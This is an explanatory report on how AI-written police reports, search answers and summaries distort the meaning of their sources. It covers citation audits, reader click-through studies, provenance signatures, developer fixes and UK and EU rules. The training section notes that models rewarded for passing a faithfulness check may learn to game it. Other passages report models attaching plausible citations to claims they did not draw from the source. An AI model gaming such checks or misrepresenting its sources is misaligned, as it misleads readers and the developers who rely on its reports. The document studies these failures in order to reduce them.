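Reading a draft can change a reviewer's memory of the event, so a reviewer who relies on memory to check the draft may miss its errors. In the study by Sim and colleagues, 44.8 percent of people who had read about the wrong sign still chose the right one. Even if all of them had noticed and corrected the mistake, more than half of the misleading summaries would have gone through unchanged. The share would probably be higher, since some of the correct answers were guesses. If an officer later testifies, the testimony may seem to confirm the report even though it partly comes from it.

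Officers at a real incident may remember more than volunteers paid a few dollars to watch a short cartoon, or less if they were under stress. They should also spot an error about their own actions more easily than one about a road sign. But the evidence on real reports is not encouraging. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, cite studies in which errors could remain even after officers reviewed the drafts. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a drafting tool did not change how long reports took to complete. It also describes another system for analysing body-camera audio that two US police departments used routinely although nobody had assessed its accuracy.

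People can review AI text better when they have more than memory to check it against. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or partly false. The false details impaired people's memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Two safeguards largely reduced these effects: actively looking for errors while reading, and watching the body-camera footage.

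A reviewer who watches the footage is therefore a much better safeguard than one who only reads and signs the draft. But watching footage takes longer than reading, so if the software itself saves no time, a department that requires this check may spend more time on each report than before.

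## Can citations and provenance records lead readers back to the source's meaning?

A police officer who doubts a drafted report can watch the footage. The nearest equivalent for a reader of an AI answer is the link at the end of a sentence. The link helps only if the reader opens it and the page supports the sentence, and often at least one of these conditions fails.

### Counting the links that work

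Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that later audits have adapted. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Here is an invented answer about a sleeping pill, with five statements and six links (A to F):

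| Statement | Links | What the linked pages contain | Fully supported? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial had 84 participants. | A | The same number | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| People fall asleep sooner and wake less often. | B, C | The first half on B, the second on C | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The pill improves sleep. | D | It "may improve sleep in people over 65" | No | 0 of 1 |
| The pill went on sale in March. | none | | No | |
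| Headache is the most common side effect. | E, F | The same fact on E, the maker's home page on F | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 60 percent. Four of the six links count, so precision is 67 percent. Pages B and C each support only half of their statement, but both count because together they cover all of it. Page D also gives partial support, but it doesn't count because its statement goes further than the page by leaving out "may" and the age limit. A grader who overlooked those omissions would accept both the statement and the link, which would raise recall to 80 percent and precision to 83 percent.

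Recall and precision are each easy to inflate alone. An answer that links every statement to every page on the web has high recall but very low precision. An answer with 50 statements, only one of which has a link, has perfect precision if that link supports its statement, but a recall of 2 percent. Neither measure accounts for information the answer left out.

### Audits from 2023 to 2026

Liu and colleagues ran 1,450 queries on each of four AI search products in early 2023. Human annotators first rated how helpful each answer seemed, then checked its links.

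| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Liu and colleagues found that products with more reliable links tended to seem less helpful. They report a correlation of −0.96 between link reliability (precision) and helpfulness, but it rests on only four products.

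In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested a more basic skill, identifying the article an excerpt came from. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, its researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers, choosing only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools often guessed when they should have declined to answer. Several gave made-up links or linked to copies of the article on other sites. Paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than free ones, and a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

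The best-known audit of medical answers is SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline that splits an answer into statements and compares each one with its cited sources. In the 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88 percent of the time on whether a source was relevant. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models and 800 questions. Between 50 and 90 percent of the models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported. Unless these responses were only about two statements long, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of the responses.

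*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), the newest audit, also concerns health. In September 2026, the researchers put 3,611 medical questions to Google and checked the AI Overviews with HallOumi, the detector Oumi had used in its own test. HallOumi found support for 47.1 percent of the cited statements it could check. One Overview contained advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but that advice was not on any of the cited pages.

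HallOumi is stricter than people, so the researchers corrected the figure using 100 statements that people had also judged. Of the 67 statements that people considered supported, HallOumi accepted 51, or 76.1 percent. It also accepted 3 of the other 33, or 9.1 percent. If *p* is the true share of supported statements, then

0.471 = 0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 56.7 percent. The sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 69 percent.

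A further 20.8 percent of all statements in these Overviews were factual but had no citation. If these count as unsupported, as they would for Liu and colleagues, recall is about 40 percent. The questions were long and difficult, so this figure doesn't show that AI search has become worse since 2023. On the trending searches described earlier, only 11 percent of claims in AI Overviews lacked support.

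Today's links usually lead to a real page on the right topic, as Onweller and colleagues found for models from the three largest companies. The harder problem is that the page may support only part of the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models gave to real biomedical papers. An LLM judge found that 37.4 percent fully supported the claim, 46.7 percent supported part of it and 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6 percent. A reader who opened one of the partly supporting papers would find the right subject and much of the claim, and could easily miss that the paper was more cautious or covered fewer people.

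### Few readers open the links

The best evidence on what readers do comes from *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026), a field experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. One group saw Google as usual. For a second group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A third group used AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query.

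AI Overviews reduced organic clicks, meaning unpaid clicks through to other websites, by 39.8 percent. They increased zero-click searches, in which the user visits no outside website, by 34.5 percent. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, gives the underlying numbers from the June 2026 version of the paper:

| Searches that triggered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
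| Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no organic click | 73% | 54% |

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than comparing searches that happen to have an Overview with those that don't. Clicks didn't differ between the two groups on searches that triggered no Overview, as expected if Overviews caused the difference on the other searches. But Overviews are only part of the reason people don't read sources, since more than half of the searches that triggered one ended without a click even when it was hidden.

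Participants who had seen Overviews for two weeks clicked less, but they rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it no higher than those who hadn't seen them. These ratings covered Google as a whole, and only about 41 percent of searches triggered an Overview, so the survey could have missed a small benefit. It also didn't test whether people found the right answer. People sent to AI Mode were less satisfied by more than a point on a five-point scale, but so many left that group that Agarwal and Sen treat its results as exploratory.

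Most of the remaining clicks went to ordinary results, not to the pages cited in the Overview. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that links inside Overviews drew about 8 percent of all clicks. If that share applies to the 0.37 clicks per search in the table, people followed a cited link about three times in every 100 searches with an Overview. In browsing data that the Pew Research Center collected from 900 American adults in March 2025, the rate was 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*.

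People describe their habits differently. *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview* (Tobitt, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,000 American adults for a marketing agency. When asked how often they click a link in the search results after reading an Overview, 13.3 percent said every time, 30.5 percent often, 41.5 percent sometimes, 10.3 percent rarely and only 4.4 percent never.

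The survey and the experiment contradict each other less than they seem to. If "often" means 60 percent of the time, "sometimes" 20 percent and "rarely" 5 percent, the survey answers imply a click after about 40 percent of Overviews, compared with 27 percent in the experiment. People probably overstate how often they click, but someone who clicks after one Overview in ten can honestly answer "sometimes". The survey question also covered any link in the results, so the answers are weak evidence of how many people check a cited source.

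Many people don't need to check the source, such as someone who only wants to know when a shop closes. The low rates of checking are more worrying for medical or political questions, where a missing condition can change what the reader should do.

### Links persuade people who don't open them

A link can affect a reader who never opens it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 American adults. The answers covered nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Some people saw the answers without links. Others saw the same text with links that were randomly either valid or wrong, including invented and broken ones.

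Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and wrong links did so about as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. But the effect was significant for only three of the nine questions when Li and Aral analysed them separately. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so links encouraged some checking.

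In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a commercial chatbot. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have found problems, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

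The extra trust could do harm, because medical Overviews with links were no more accurate than those without. Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade the answers against criteria written by doctors. Overviews with no sources received 40.4 percent of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources received 39.2 percent. Among Overviews with sources, the share of supported statements had almost no correlation with the score (0.01, or 0.06 for short questions). Google also omitted sources more often when a bad answer could do serious harm, in 17.6 percent of Overviews for high-risk questions compared with 6.4 percent for low-risk ones.

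For news, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no significant link between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third for accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them second most often but ranked fifth. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

One explanation is that models often answer from what they learned in training and attach a source that looks suitable. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss that examined a model's internals for evidence of this. The study found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether its statement came from the cited passage. A correctly formatted citation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the source.

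### Designs that make checking easier

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, raises three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. It argues that an ordinary list of links often shows only whether the source exists. Stronger designs are mostly meant to show whether it supports the claim.

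Some of them change the order of the system's steps. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* sets out three ways for a model to answer a patient's question with citations to particular sentences in a hospital note. The model can add citations as it writes, add them after writing the whole answer, or receive a fixed set of sentences and write only from those. The last method is the soundest in principle because the model has the evidence before it makes a claim, but it still can't stop the model from turning "may" into "is". For the other two, Onweller and colleagues cite a comparison that found a trade-off between how many statements get a citation and how often the citation is right.

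**Verbatim quotation.** Quotations are the easiest claims to check because a program only has to search the source for the exact text, without an LLM judge. A paraphrase inside quotation marks, such as the altered "savage pay cuts" in the broadcasters' study, would fail. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* applied this kind of check to every quotation that the tools reported.

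An exact quotation can still mislead. If the source states that "the pill improves sleep in people over 65, but the difference may be due to chance", a system could quote only "the pill improves sleep". Showing the whole sentence, and preferably the sentences around it, would prevent this. Quotation can also make answers less useful. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision in the test by Liu and colleagues partly because it copied so much from its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution. The linked pages supported those sentences, but the sentences didn't answer the question.

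A link can open a page at the relevant sentence and highlight it, so the reader doesn't have to search a long report. Some developers' tools already make this possible. Onweller and colleagues mention an Anthropic feature that returns the exact character position of the cited text in the source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a related method that traces each claim in a medical answer to a source passage so that errors can be corrected one at a time.

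A link to the exact passage also lets readers see within seconds, rather than minutes, that the passage doesn't support the claim. Oumi often found such mismatches in AI Overviews.

**Source and summary side by side.** None of these designs draws attention to a change in certainty as directly as placing the two sentences next to each other:

| Source | Summary |
|---|---|
| The pill **may** improve sleep **in people over 65**. | The pill improves sleep. |

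When the source and the summary appear side by side, the reader doesn't have to leave the page, and software can highlight words that have no counterpart. There seems to be no experiment on whether this helps readers of ordinary AI summaries, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Body-camera footage helped people who had read a false police report, but few people who asked the deceptive video assistant went on to check the video. Side-by-side display probably works best for people whose job is to check, such as editors and translators. It also suits a summary of one document better than an answer based on eight pages.

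A program could compare each sentence with its source and flag those without support. In a sample of 100 statements from Agnoli and colleagues, a checker like HallOumi would have flagged 30 of the 33 that people considered unsupported. It would also have flagged 16 of the 67 that people considered supported, so about one flag in three would have been a false alarm. Readers might soon learn to ignore the flags.

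Flags can also make readers distrust the wrong things. Li and Aral tested a similar design that highlighted text in orange where the model's confidence was low and, in one version, also in green where it was high. Both versions reduced trust in the whole answer, though the one with green reduced it less. People who saw highlights also clicked less and spent less time on the results than people who saw plain AI answers. Highlights showing whether the source supported a sentence might work better because they would give readers something specific to check, but Li and Aral did not test them.

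### What a signature can prove

Readers have had to trust that a linked page is the original and that nobody has altered it. Signed provenance records address this problem. The most prominent standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It has mainly been used for photographs and video, but the same method works for text.

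1. The publisher's software computes a hash of the article, a short code that acts as a fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash.
2. The software writes a record containing the hash and other information, such as the publisher's name, the date and any editing tools used.
3. The publisher signs the record with a secret digital key.
4. The reader's software computes the hash of the text it received and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses the publisher's public key to check the signature.

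If both checks succeed, the text is exactly what the key holder signed. The checks don't show that the article is true, and the date and other details are only as reliable as the signer. A missing record proves very little, because most text has never had one and copying a paragraph into an email or chatbot usually removes the record.

The method is built to detect any change in the characters, so it can't distinguish a faithful paraphrase from a distorted one. Suppose a publisher signs the sentence in the first row:

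| Text | Matches the signed hash? | Faithful to the original? |
|---|---|---|
| The pill may improve sleep in people over 65. | Yes | Yes |
| In people over 65, the pill may improve sleep. | No | Yes |
| Die Tablette verbessert möglicherweise den Schlaf von Menschen über 65. | No | Yes |
| The pill improves sleep. | No | No |

The reordered sentence and the accurate German translation fail the check, just as the overstatement does. An AI company could avoid this problem by signing the summary itself. C2PA records can list earlier files as "ingredients", so a record could show which system produced the summary and which article it used. But the record wouldn't certify that the summary preserves the article's meaning, because the signing process doesn't compare the two texts.

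Such a record would have other uses. When Apple's software wrote a false headline that appeared under the BBC's name, a signed record could have shown readers that the wording came from Apple. Without a hash of each page as the AI system read it, auditors can't tell whether an answer misreported a weather page or the page changed an hour later.

Signatures are most useful for preserving meaning when combined with quotation. If a publisher signed each paragraph separately, a reader's software could confirm that a quoted paragraph was genuine without trusting the AI company, and the reader could then compare it with the AI's version. But a "verified source" badge next to a paraphrase could easily mislead readers. Many would probably assume it covered the AI's wording too, since people in Li and Aral's experiment trusted answers more because of links that led nowhere.

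## What can developers, publishers and regulators do?

Few readers open the links in an AI answer, so the best time to correct a change of meaning is before anyone reads the answer. Developers have several methods for this, but most target invented or contradicted facts, and their tests seldom measure whether the output keeps a source's hedges, such as "may". Publishers and regulators have concentrated instead on who gets the traffic and the money.

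### Checking a draft and revising it

The most direct method treats the model's first version as a draft.

1. The model writes a summary or an answer.
2. A program splits it into claims and finds the source passage closest to each one.
3. A checker, usually another language model, decides whether the passage supports the claim.
4. The model rewrites each failed claim from the passage or deletes it.
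5. The checker reads the new version, because a revision can add errors of its own.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested a related method, Chain-of-Verification, in 2023. A model drafted short biographies, wrote questions to check its statements, answered them separately and revised the drafts. The share of correct facts rose from 55.9 to 71.4 percent, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The average biography therefore lost roughly 3.8 wrong facts and 0.5 correct ones.

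Losing some correct statements in exchange for greater factuality is a good trade for a biography. In a summary, the value of the trade depends on which correct statements are lost, since a caveat is easy to cut. The model in this test also worked from memory, with no source text, so the gain was in factuality rather than faithfulness to a source.

Checking also takes time. An AI Overview contains about 13 claims, so checking the whole Overview means at least 13 extra comparisons before the answer appears. Deleting sentences that fail the check can leave the remaining text choppy.

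### Choosing among several drafts

A system can instead write several drafts and show the one that a checker scores highest. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues gained only a few percentage points this way, but their checker was weak by today's standards.

Suppose that 10 percent of drafts are unfaithful, and that a checker catches 80 percent of these but wrongly rejects 8 percent of the faithful ones. If the system keeps writing until a draft passes, 2.4 percent of the texts readers see will be unfaithful, and the system will write an average of about 1.2 drafts per text. This assumes that each draft is an independent attempt. A model that misreads a difficult passage once will often misread it again, so the real gain would be smaller.

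The method looks well suited to hedges, because models often keep a hedge in some drafts and drop it in others. If a model keeps "may" in 45 percent of its paraphrases, at least one of four independent drafts will keep it 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.55<sup>4</sup>). The checker then has to pick the right draft. The certainty judge that Belem and colleagues built could do this in principle, but it agrees only modestly with human readers, which would limit the benefit. No published study seems to have tested this combination.

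### Training models to be faithful

Developers can train models to summarize more faithfully, which takes extra work during development instead of for each answer. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* compared three ways of training a model on summaries in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. All three improved faithfulness, and unlikelihood training worked best.

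Ordinary training raises the probability *p* of each word in an example by minimising −log *p*. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of words marked as errors by minimising −log(1 − *p*). If a model gives "causes" a probability of 0.55 where the source has "may cause", the penalty is 0.80. At a probability of 0.10, it is 0.11. The penalty applies only if the annotator, GPT-4o, marked "causes" as an error. If it did not, training would make the overstatement more likely.

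Developers can also let the model write freely and reward it when its output passes a check for faithfulness to the source. The model may then learn to pass the check with text that is less useful to readers, for example by copying the article's first sentence.

A reward based on entailment also discourages overstated certainty but not added hedging. "Smoking causes cancer" supports the weaker claim "smoking may cause cancer", so a model can earn the reward while adding hedges. A reward for preserving certainty would have to penalise shifts in both directions, for instance by subtracting |*c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)|, where *c* is the expressed certainty. That would require a better estimate of *c* than anyone has yet, because models tend to learn to exploit errors in the estimate during training.

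### Matching words to a degree of confidence

Other methods deal directly with hedges, but only those that express the model's own doubt. In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which Eikema and colleagues proposed in 2025, a model answers each training question several times. The developers add "likely" or "possibly" based on how well the answers agree with each other, then fine-tune the model on the hedged answers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report that this made the model's hedges match its confidence more closely.

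Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the answering model unchanged and edit its answer afterwards. Here is how their method might handle a question about when a bridge opened:

1. The model answers 20 times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. If 14 give 1932, the confidence μ is 0.70.
2. A formula fitted to questions with known answers corrects for the model's usual overconfidence: μ′ = σ(*w* · logit(μ) + *b*). Here logit(μ) is ln(μ/(1 − μ)) and σ reverses it. If *w* is 0.8 and *b* is −0.5, then 0.70 becomes 0.54.
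3. The program searches a prepared list for the five hedges that readers would take to mean about 0.54. Each entry records a spread of readings, because people disagree about what "probably" means.
4. An editing model rewrites the answer with their help, perhaps as "The bridge may well have opened in 1932."

The researchers tested five open models on three sets of questions. This way of estimating confidence shrank the gap between expressed confidence and actual accuracy by 45 to 59 percent. It also did much better than simply asking a model to hedge. Its drawbacks are that it needs 20 answers to each question and that the wording was rated by three small language models standing in for readers.

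Using the method unchanged on summaries could make them worse. Suppose the source says that a pill "may improve sleep", but all 20 summaries say that it "improves sleep". Their agreement would count as high confidence, so the editor would keep the firm claim even though the researchers who ran the trial were unsure of their result. One of the three tests used questions about a given passage, but it scored whether the answer was correct, not whether it was as cautious as the passage.

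A better version for summaries would estimate the certainty of the source sentence and look up a phrase to match, without needing the 20 answers. The list of phrases would probably help, because models are poor at choosing the phrase themselves. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models the exact figures for likelihood and uncertainty, and the models still chose badly calibrated words. Yeh and colleagues found that an editor given the list matched the intended confidence much more closely than one given only the numbers.

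So far, though, the tested remedy for lost hedges is the plain instruction to preserve the source's certainty, which only partly works.

### The broadcasters' standard

Publishers can't retrain a company's model, but they can define what they want from it. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, a companion to the EBU study, set out four criteria for a good answer to a news question:

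- Its facts and quotations are accurate.
- It gives the necessary context, including the main viewpoints and the right level of certainty.
- It separates opinion from fact and attributes opinions correctly.
- It supports its key claims with suitable sources that readers can check.

They also describe 38 ways to fail, with examples from the study. Several are changes of meaning that a reader would struggle to notice:

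| What the source or the facts support | What the assistant wrote |
|---|---|
| The French politician Jordan Bardella lacks "preparation". | He lacks "experience". |
| The UK has had seven cases of bird flu. | The UK and Europe have had seven. |
| Czech law neither bans nor permits surrogacy. | Surrogacy is illegal there. |
| A politician praises NATO's security guarantees in an interview. | NATO offers the best guarantees in modern history, as plain fact. |

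The toolkit is useful to test designers because it separates problems that a single score would combine. But it sets no pass mark, and of the 38 failures it lists, 14 concern sourcing and none is specifically about a dropped hedge. The closest is an "over-confident tone", which Yezza and colleagues define relative to the certainty that the facts warrant. That is a sensible standard for a search answer, but an assistant could meet it by toning down an article that overclaims, which would not preserve the source's own certainty.

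### Writing the short version first

A publisher can also write its own summary. If an AI system displayed that summary word for word, it could not change the meaning, but AI systems usually rewrite what they retrieve.

Research described earlier suggests how to write summaries that keep their meaning when rewritten. Search systems pass selected passages to the model, so a limit such as "in people over 65" is less likely to be lost if it is in the same sentence as the claim than if it comes two paragraphs later. In Kwon's tests, doubts in a labelled field survived compression better than doubts in brackets, so a line such as "Certainty: preliminary" might help. Sumner and colleagues found no drop in news coverage for press releases that contained caveats.

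These are reasonable guesses, but nobody seems to have tested whether author-written summaries make AI answers more faithful. They also depend on authors being honest. Press releases, which are often summaries by the researchers' own institutions, show that authors can exaggerate too.

### What it costs to refuse

A publisher that doesn't trust AI summaries may want to stay out of them. Until recently, a site could keep its text out of Google's AI Overviews only by giving up its text preview in ordinary search results or leaving the results altogether.

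On June 3, 2026, Google began testing a separate switch that lets some British site owners opt out of its AI search features, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). Sites that opt out get no visits or impressions from AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI summaries in Google's Discover feed, but their position in ordinary results stays the same. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google plans to offer the switch worldwide.

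The direct loss looks small for most pages. At the click rate in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, each of the eight pages that a typical Overview cites would get about one visit per 270 searches. Some pages will lose much more than this average, and a publisher may value being named even when nobody clicks.

A publisher that refuses alone also gains little, because the Overview will usually still appear, using other sites as sources, and still draw clicks away from the ordinary results. Publishers would have more influence if many refused together. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports a call for them to use the switch, but also reports that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing.

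Publishers that opt out of Google's AI answers stop Google from misreporting their articles under their names. But if the publishers that opt out are the careful ones, readers will get answers based on worse sources.

### The British rules

The switch arrived on the day the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made such controls compulsory. In October 2025, the regulator had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allowed the CMA to impose rules on the company. It had also found that news publishers lost traffic after AI Overviews launched, as Fortune (2026) reported.

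The legal text is the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. It covers AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives the reasoning and records what the CMA dropped or rejected after consultation.

| Measure | Does it protect publishers' income? | Does it protect meaning? |
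|---|---|---|
| Right to withhold content from AI answers and AI training | Yes, mainly by strengthening publishers in negotiations | Only by removing the text |
| No lower ranking for sites that refuse | Yes | No |
| Data on impressions and clicks | Yes | No |
| Clear, accurate attribution with access to the source | Partly | Partly, because readers can check |
| Explanation of how Google ensures and measures factuality | No | Indirectly |
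| Factuality metrics (dropped) | No | It could have exposed errors |
| Complaints process for misattributed content (rejected) | Partly | It could have corrected errors |

The remaining rules mostly protect income. An AI Overview that changed "may improve" to "improves" would probably still satisfy the attribution rule if it linked clearly to the right page.

Google argued that it already had good reason to attribute its sources and keep answers accurate. It warned that a stricter attribution rule could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. It also said that information about factuality would be useless to publishers but could help rivals and people trying to game its systems.

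The CMA accepted some of this. It dropped the factuality metrics because a rule for Google alone could put the company at a disadvantage, and because it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services. The first reason is fair, since people couldn't compare Google's figures with anyone else's. The second is partly circular, because such evidence is hard to collect while no company publishes figures. Independent audits such as the one by Xu and colleagues can provide some of it, but they depend on what outsiders can collect from the results page.

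Some publishers also wanted a way to request corrections. The CMA considered this too onerous for a search engine that indexes billions of websites. It pointed instead to Google's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and to publishers' ability to withdraw the affected pages. A publisher whose article Google misreports may therefore have to either tolerate the error or disappear from the answer. Google told the CMA that withdrawing single pages wouldn't solve systemic problems, because its answers vary from one occasion to the next.

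The CMA gave Google until December 3, 2026, to comply, and three more months to let sites withdraw individual pages. According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must also explain how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing attribution. The CMA announced in June that Google must publish compliance reports every six months for the first year. These reports may show how Google measures factuality, even without giving the scores. The CMA says a separate requirement on fair ranking, which also covers AI Overviews, gives businesses a way to raise concerns.

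### Europe and the duty to label

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) reports that officials were concerned about how little power publishers had to refuse, and that the case also covers Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI. Like most of the British rules, the investigation concerns control and payment more than meaning. The law firm Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* argues that Britain's publisher rules go further than the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main law on large online platforms. The EBU has also pressed European regulators to use existing laws on information integrity.

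Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. It exempts systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Under this wording, whether a translation tool has to mark its output could depend on how faithful the translation is. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

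A label shows readers that AI wrote the text, but not which sentence is wrong. Labeling also made no clear difference in the memory experiment by Sim and colleagues.

### Defamation claims

Courts deal with meaning more directly, but only when a false statement damages someone's reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an early American case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, and it wrote that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters had no part in that suit.

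In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The court found that ChatGPT had warned the journalist about its limits, that the journalist had not believed the claim, and that Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that the claim had harmed him.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google the same year. It alleged that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Google replied that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. If the company can prove the cancellations, its claim of harm is much stronger than Walters's. The argument that readers were warned may also be weaker when an answer appears above ordinary search results without anyone asking for it.

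Defamation law can cover some changes in certainty, such as when a summary turns "is accused of fraud" into "committed fraud", which could damage a person's reputation. Turning "may improve sleep" into "improves sleep" defames nobody, so a reader who takes the wrong pill because of that change would need a different kind of legal claim.
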